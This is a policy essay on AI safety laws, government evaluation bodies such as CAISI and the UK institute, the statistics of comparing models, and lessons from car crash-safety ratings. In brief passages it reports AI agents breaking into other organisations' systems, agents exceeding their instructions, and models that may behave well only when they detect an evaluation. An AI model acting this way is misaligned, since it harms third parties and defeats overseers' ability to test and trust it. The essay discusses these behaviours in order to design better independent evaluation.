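Anthropic endorsed both California bills in August 2026, and OpenAI endorsed them on the day Newsom signed them. OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, wrote that the company would prefer national requirements, but "California can help establish the rules of the road" until Congress acts.

One explanation is that both companies want checks that people will believe. Their models had broken into other organisations' systems that year, and customers have good reason to doubt an evaluator that a company chose on its own terms. Approval from an IVO that meets public criteria would be more convincing. When the companies supported SB 813, the bill no longer offered special protection in court, so that protection can't explain their support.

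The less generous explanation is that they prefer rules they can meet more easily than their rivals can. Tech Jacks Solutions, a consultancy, notes that leading developers have reasons to support regulation that smaller competitors find burdensome. A $1 million audit would cost 0.01% of revenue for a company that takes in $10 billion, but 2% for one that takes in $50 million. Desai also warns that expensive assessments could exclude smaller firms.

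This explanation doesn't fit start-ups very well, because California requires no audits and Illinois exempts any developer with less than $500 million in revenue. It fits larger rivals better. OpenAI and Anthropic have years of experience with METR and other evaluators, while METR hasn't published a joint assessment with Google, Meta or xAI. If big customers start asking for an IVO's report, OpenAI and Anthropic will have a head start. They can also help shape the criteria through California's working groups. CNBC quotes critics who compare letting AI companies write the rules to relying on the biggest banks to prevent a financial crisis.

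Both motives are probably present, and the California endorsements are weak evidence of which is stronger, because the laws require so little of developers. Support for Illinois's law is better evidence of a willingness to be checked, since that law imposes audits and fines. OpenAI backed it while industry trade groups opposed it, according to da Costa's *America's Toughest AI Safety Law Just Passed in Illinois*.

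The blog anintent adds that Anthropic claims it was the first developer to support the Illinois law. It also reports that OpenAI had earlier supported a separate Illinois bill that would have let developers avoid liability for catastrophic harm. If that is right, OpenAI was willing to pay for audits, which might cost $1 million a year, but wanted to avoid liability for a catastrophe, which under the Illinois definition can involve more than $1 billion in damage.

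OpenAI has also told one of the FRONTIER Act's sponsors that it supports the bill's IVO provision. The provision would subject the company to a stricter check than any state now requires, but it would also replace a growing number of state audit rules with one national system. A company that operates in every state could want a single system for reasons unrelated to safety or hurting its rivals.

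### No public ranking

None of these measures requires anyone to rank developers. California's register lists auditors, and both of the state's laws disclaim any state endorsement. Under the FRONTIER Act's licensing rules, IVOs judge each company's precautions separately and send their reports to the government through a secure channel. The EU's AI Office receives detailed reports on many developers' models, but neither the AI Act nor the code requires it to publish a comparison. Auditors under the White House Accord report to each company's own board.

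Illinois comes closest to letting the public compare developers, because people will be able to read audit summaries for several of them from 2028. The state's own yearly report, due from 2029, won't help much because the law requires its information about safety incidents to be anonymous and combined. Newspapers or researchers could compare the audit summaries, but each audit measures a company against its own framework, so a company may have the fewest failures only because it promised the least.

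## What an independent measurement body would do

To show which developer is safest, one institution would have to run the same measurements on all of them and publish the results. No institution does all of this today, although several government bodies do parts of it.

### The missing job

A measurement body would choose its tests before it saw any results, so that it couldn't later drop a test on which a favoured company did badly. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests models for the US government, did this when it evaluated the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026. On the tests DeepSeek had chosen to report, the model looked about as capable as American models released two months earlier, but it was about eight months behind on the tests CAISI had chosen in advance (CAISI, 2026).

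The body would also keep some questions secret so that developers couldn't train their models on them. DeepSeek's model scored 90% on a public set of science questions, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 91%. On a private programming test built by CAISI, DeepSeek's model scored 44% and Opus 4.6 scored 60%. The larger gap doesn't prove that DeepSeek trained on the public questions, because the two tests measure different skills, but a private test avoids that doubt. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's industry department, argues that evaluators need to withhold a large share of their questions, since developers can use published ones to generate similar training material. It also argues that impartial outside bodies are well suited to keeping the withheld questions.

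Testing every model under equal conditions is hard because an identical prompt may suit one developer's models better than another's, much as Anthropic's tools suited Claude in the 2025 cross-tests. The body could spend equal staff time and computing power finding the setup in which each model performs best, then score every answer by the same rules.

An independent measurement body would publish its results with a margin of error and correct its mistakes. If the answer key turned out to be wrong for ten of 200 questions, the body would need to rescore every model, because the errors might have lowered one model's score by five points and left another's unchanged.

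If nine developers each released four major models a year, testing them all would take 36 rounds. At $500,000 a round, that would cost $18 million a year. The industry could easily afford this, but it is nearly twice the American centre's budget.

### The nearest existing bodies

| | Main task | Access to models | Money | What it publishes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | Studying and testing the risks of advanced AI | By agreement with developers, or by using released models | About $80 million a year | Reports on trends, research, tests of some named models |
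| US centre (CAISI) | Testing for national security; the industry's main contact in government | The same | $10 million a year | Comparisons of Chinese and American models; guidance |
| International network of institutes | Agreeing on good methods | Through its members | Members do the work | Guidance for evaluators |

*The British figure is an estimate from the American budget, which is about an eighth as large.*

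CAISI has the access a measurement body would want. It made agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2024 and with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. Developers often give it models with reduced safeguards or none, so it can see what they can do. By May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, according to *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, published by CAISI's parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

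The comparisons CAISI publishes mainly concern Chinese models. For example, it found that Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking lagged behind leading American models. This focus partly reflects CAISI's instructions. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Update* (2026) lists publishing evaluations of Chinese models, where appropriate, among its tasks. An American agency that rates Chinese competitors poorly invites some of the same suspicion a rival developer would. CAISI did take precautions with DeepSeek. It reproduced one of the company's own results to check that it had set up the model correctly, and it reported that the model cost less to run than a comparable American one on five of seven tests.

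The centre's independence looks weaker than its methods. By November 2026, it had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), had no permanent leader, and had instructions to report informally to a White House office, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026). The government had hired a director in April and fired him within days. The centre had also stopped publishing its research on models, and critics feared that officials might alter or suppress its findings to please the industry.

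It still published some work. In October, it and two other agencies released guidance on handling incidents in which AI agents exceed their instructions, according to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* (2026). It also worked with the data company Scale AI on a private test of 600 chemistry questions that could have both harmless and dangerous uses. Scale ran the test on about 30 models and found that they usually answered even when they recognised a possible danger, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. But outsiders can't check how the government tests new models. The White House finished a voluntary testing framework in August but hadn't published it when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) appeared. It later refused to give key documents about the framework to a nonprofit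 that had sued for them, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

The British institute has more money and sometimes works with the American one. In July 2026, the two institutes tested how well Moonshot's newer model, Kimi K3, could carry out cyberattacks. In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) gives the American result only as an average and doesn't name the models it covers. The institutes had switched off the American models' outer safeguards, while Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting the attacks. The comparison therefore shows what the models can do, but gives little indication of how much the versions on sale could help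 a criminal.

Both institutes belong to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. The network finished its first guidance for outside evaluators around the time of a meeting in Seoul in July 2026, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

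*Best Practice*, from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, would be useful to a measurement body. It tells evaluators to work out how many questions they need, report uncertainty, look for cheating, and record any sign that a model has recognised a test. But it covers only tests that a computer can grade, most of them tests of ability. It leaves out attacks on safeguards, tests of AI agents, and tests of how a model tends to behave, which a safety comparison would need most. The network plans to work on agents next.

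A separate NIST programme comes closest to being an independent measurement body. In its AI Technology Evaluation, launched in July 2026, outside groups supply private data and developers volunteer their models. NIST (2026) plans to publish a leaderboard with named models, scores and margins of error. The programme started with three tests and results from one model. Its first subjects are quantum dots, genomics and events in videos, according to NIST's *FAQs*, so it doesn't yet measure safety.

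### Why none of them ranks developers

CAISI has ranked named models by ability, but neither it nor the other bodies rank developers by safety. An ability score can't replace a safety score. In cybersecurity, for example, the highest-scoring model may be the most dangerous if its safeguards fail.

The institutes probably have several reasons for not going further. They need developers' permission to test unreleased models, and a company that came last might stop giving it. A precise list of the models easiest to misuse would also help attackers. Governments may be reluctant to give low grades to their own countries' companies, and NIST warns that nobody should treat its results as an endorsement of a product. These concerns apply less to broad grades for released models, which private groups such as FAR.AI and Gray Swan have already compared.

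### How many tasks it takes to tell two models apart

Even an independent body could publish a ranking that doesn't reflect real differences between models. If one developer's model passes 60 of 100 safety tasks and another's passes 66 of a different 100 drawn from the same large pool, the second may have scored higher only because its tasks were easier.

The standard error measures how much a result tends to vary by luck. For the difference between these two pass rates, it is

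√(0.60 × 0.40/100 + 0.66 × 0.34/100) = 0.068, or 6.8 percentage points.

The 95% margin of error is 1.96 times the standard error, or about 13 points. The second model could be anywhere from seven points worse than the first to 19 points better, so the test doesn't show which is better.

| Tasks for each model | 95% margin on the difference | Chance of detecting a real 6-point gap |
|---|---|---|
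| 100 | 13 points | 14% |
| 500 | 6 points | 50% |
| 1,000 | 4 points | 80% |

With 500 tasks per model, the margin of error is as large as a six-point gap between two models, so the test would detect a real gap of that size only about half the time. Raising that chance to 80% takes about 1,000 tasks per model.

The body could often use fewer tasks if it gave both models the same ones. If the higher-scoring model passed all 60 tasks that the other passed plus six more, luck would produce a result that one-sided only about 3% of the time. But if it passed 20 tasks that the other failed and failed 14 that the other passed, luck would produce a gap at least that large about 39% of the time. The totals are 60 and 66 in both cases, so publishing only the totals would omit useful evidence.

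Preparing a test can also use up questions. As a rule of thumb, the network suggests that evaluators use 70–80% of their questions to find the best way to prompt a model and save the rest for the final score. An evaluator with 500 questions might therefore have only 100 left for the final score. The network adds that evaluators with a large supply don't need to set aside so much for preparation.

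If one model scores 66 on a fixed list of questions and another scores 60, the first did better on that list, and no margin of error is needed. The margin of error matters when readers want to know how the models would do on other, similar questions. Jamison (2026), in *NIST Publishes New Guidance to Strengthen AI Benchmark Evaluations*, describes how NIST separates performance on the test from expected performance on similar questions, because evaluators often confuse the two. Safety questions nearly always concern expected performance, since attackers won't limit themselves to what is on the test.

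Adding more questions to a bad test doesn't fix it. If a model behaves well only when it detects an evaluation, a test with a million tasks would measure its behaviour under evaluation very precisely but wouldn't show how it behaves in ordinary use.

### Bands instead of ranks

A ranking can show differences between models that are equally safe. If nine such models would each pass 60% of all possible tasks, and each is tested on its own random set of 100, the best score will on average be about 15 percentage points higher than the worst.

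Bands reduce this problem by grouping models that the test can't tell apart. CAISI's DeepSeek evaluation combined results from 16 benchmarks into one scale, where 200 extra points mean about three times the odds of solving a given task.

| Model | Score | 95% margin | Possible band |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 1,260 | ±28 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 999 | ±27 | 2 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 800 | ±28 | 3 |
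| GPT-5.4 mini | 749 | ±46 | 3 |

*Scores and margins from CAISI. The bands are an illustration.*

DeepSeek V4 Pro is 51 points ahead of GPT-5.4 mini. If the errors in the two scores are independent, the margin on the difference is √(28² + 46²), or about 54 points, so the two models belong in the same group. The other gaps are far larger than their margins. A strict ranking would count both the 51-point gap and the 261-point gap at the top as one place.

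Bands can exaggerate small differences near their edges, as when OpenAI fell from a C+ to a C over 0.03 points. A body can reduce this problem by publishing the scores and margins behind the bands, or by giving a range of possible places, such as "second to fourth". It should also avoid combining different kinds of risk into one band, because the result would depend on how they were weighted, as it does in the existing scorecards.

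### What car-safety ratings achieved

Carmakers once had little reason to compete on crash safety, because buyers couldn't tell which cars were safer. Governments and insurers changed this by running their own crash tests.

Euro NCAP, the European programme, published its first results in 1997. It grew out of work by the British transport department, and its early backers included the Swedish road authority, motoring clubs and consumer groups. Governments, motoring clubs, consumer organisations and insurers now support it. Carmakers can also pay to have their own cars tested, but they can't choose a more lenient tester or an easier test. Euro NCAP buys cars anonymously from dealers, or picks them from the factory's production if a model isn't yet on sale.

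The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) does similar work in the United States. Three insurance associations founded it in 1959, and it is still funded by car insurers, who have reason to want accurate results because they pay when people get hurt. The institute buys most of its test cars from dealers. For some well-established tests, it accepts a carmaker's own crash data and checks a sample.

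Manufacturers didn't welcome the first European results. The Rover 100 got one star out of four, its sales fell sharply, and Rover stopped making it by the end of the year. Within months, the Volvo S40 earned four stars for protecting its occupants, although carmakers had complained that the standard was so severe that no car ever could.

Cars with higher ratings also seem to protect people better in real crashes. In *How Do Euro NCAP Results Correlate with Real-Life Injury Risks?* (2002), Anders Lie and Claes Tingvall compared cars that had crashed into each other in Sweden. Occupants of cars with three or four stars had about a 30% lower risk of serious or fatal injury than those in cars with two stars or no rating. Some of that difference might come from improvements that carmakers would have made without the ratings.

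American crash tests provide clearer evidence that ratings change designs. In 2012, the insurers' institute added a test in which only a quarter of the car's front hits a barrier, as when a car clips a tree. Only three of the first 11 cars tested were rated acceptable or better. By mid-2016, 13 carmakers had changed the structure of 97 models, and nearly three-quarters of those then got the top rating.

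But the test hit only the driver's side. When the institute tested the passenger's side on seven small sport-utility vehicles that had earned the top rating, only one did equally well. Some manufacturers had strengthened the rated side. The institute responded by rating the passenger's side too.

Euro NCAP has also raised its standards over time. The Fiat Punto got five stars in 2005 and none in 2017, when Euro NCAP tested a car of largely the same design against much tougher rules. An AI rating would also need a visible date, so that readers could tell which standards it was based on.

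### Where the comparison with cars fails

A car changes little in the months after a crash test, but a developer can change an AI model's instructions or filters overnight, and customers may not notice. A rating would therefore have to lapse after a significant change, and the body would have to buy access again at random times to check for changes.

Unlike a car in a crash test, an AI model may also notice that it is being evaluated, without saying so. More realistic tests would help, as would the developer's records of ordinary use.

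The biggest difference from car testing is access. Anyone can buy a car, but nobody can buy a developer's internal agents (such as those that broke into Hugging Face), its unreleased models or a fair sample of its safety meetings.

Car ratings can also be checked against thousands of real crashes each year, to see whether highly rated cars protect people better. An AI body could check its ratings for everyday faults, such as leaked data, against complaints and insurance claims. It couldn't do this for catastrophes, which are too rare to provide such data, so people would have to trust that the tests for catastrophic risks measure something relevant.

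### Choices in designing one

A public body could have legal powers and handle classified information about weapons, but it would depend on politicians, as the American centre's recent history shows. A private one modelled on the insurers' institute would be freer to embarrass the government. But insurers have been retreating from AI, so it would need money from another source, one that developers don't control. The best arrangement may be a public body with a fixed budget for several years and a board that ministers can't dismiss at will.

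The body would also have to decide whether to rank developers or set a threshold. A ranking gives even the best company a reason to improve, but a company can rank first and still be careless if its competitors are worse. A threshold suits dangers that no developer should accept, such as a model giving substantial help with a biological weapon. To be 95% confident that a model gives such help less than 1% of the time, the body would need about 300 suitable attempts in which the model never gives it. For ordinary qualities, such as how often a model refuses harmless requests, customers would learn more from graded bands than from a pass mark.

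Voluntary access would be quicker to arrange but would leave gaps that readers couldn't interpret, as with MLCommons' grades. In 2025, Scale AI announced a scheme with the US institute in which developers could test their models privately and share the results with governments "if desired". This may help developers improve their models, but it can't produce a fair comparison of them.

A measurement body could start by rating every major model on the market, whether or not the developer agreed. CAISI could run DeepSeek's model itself because the company lets anyone download it, and anyone can buy access to most other released models. Rating unreleased models and company practices would require either consent or a law that compels access, as the EU's does for models.

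### The case against a single body

The strongest argument against giving one institution the whole job is that somebody could capture it. Developers would have a strong incentive to lobby over its tests and hire its staff. A government could also use it to favour its own companies or punish a company it disliked. One official rating is much easier to control than five competing ones, and readers with only one rating would have fewer ways to discover the interference.

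A single body would also repeat its mistakes across the whole industry. If its biology test omitted an important step in making a weapon, every developer's model could pass without being tested on that step. Two bodies that each miss 20% of dangerous faults would together miss 4% if their mistakes were independent. But if they used the same questions, they would still miss 20%.

Developers would also tune their models to the test, as the carmakers did with the driver's side. Secret questions make this harder, but a company can learn a lot from the published categories and from its own scores over several rounds. It might make a model very good at refusing chemistry questions while neglecting a danger that nobody measures. The body would have to replace its questions often and sometimes add a surprise test.

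These objections support having more than one body rather than none. American car buyers can compare ratings from two sources. According to ABC News, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration crashes cars, publishes the results and sets national standards. The insurers' institute runs its own tests, and it found the weakness at the corners of cars that had done well in the government's crash tests.

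AI could have a similar arrangement, with two or three bodies that report results in the same format but write their own secret questions and have different funders. This would cost more, and when the ratings conflicted, as they sometimes would, developers would advertise the better one, as carmakers do. But none of the bodies would need a developer's business, so a company couldn't get rid of a bad rating by hiring someone else.
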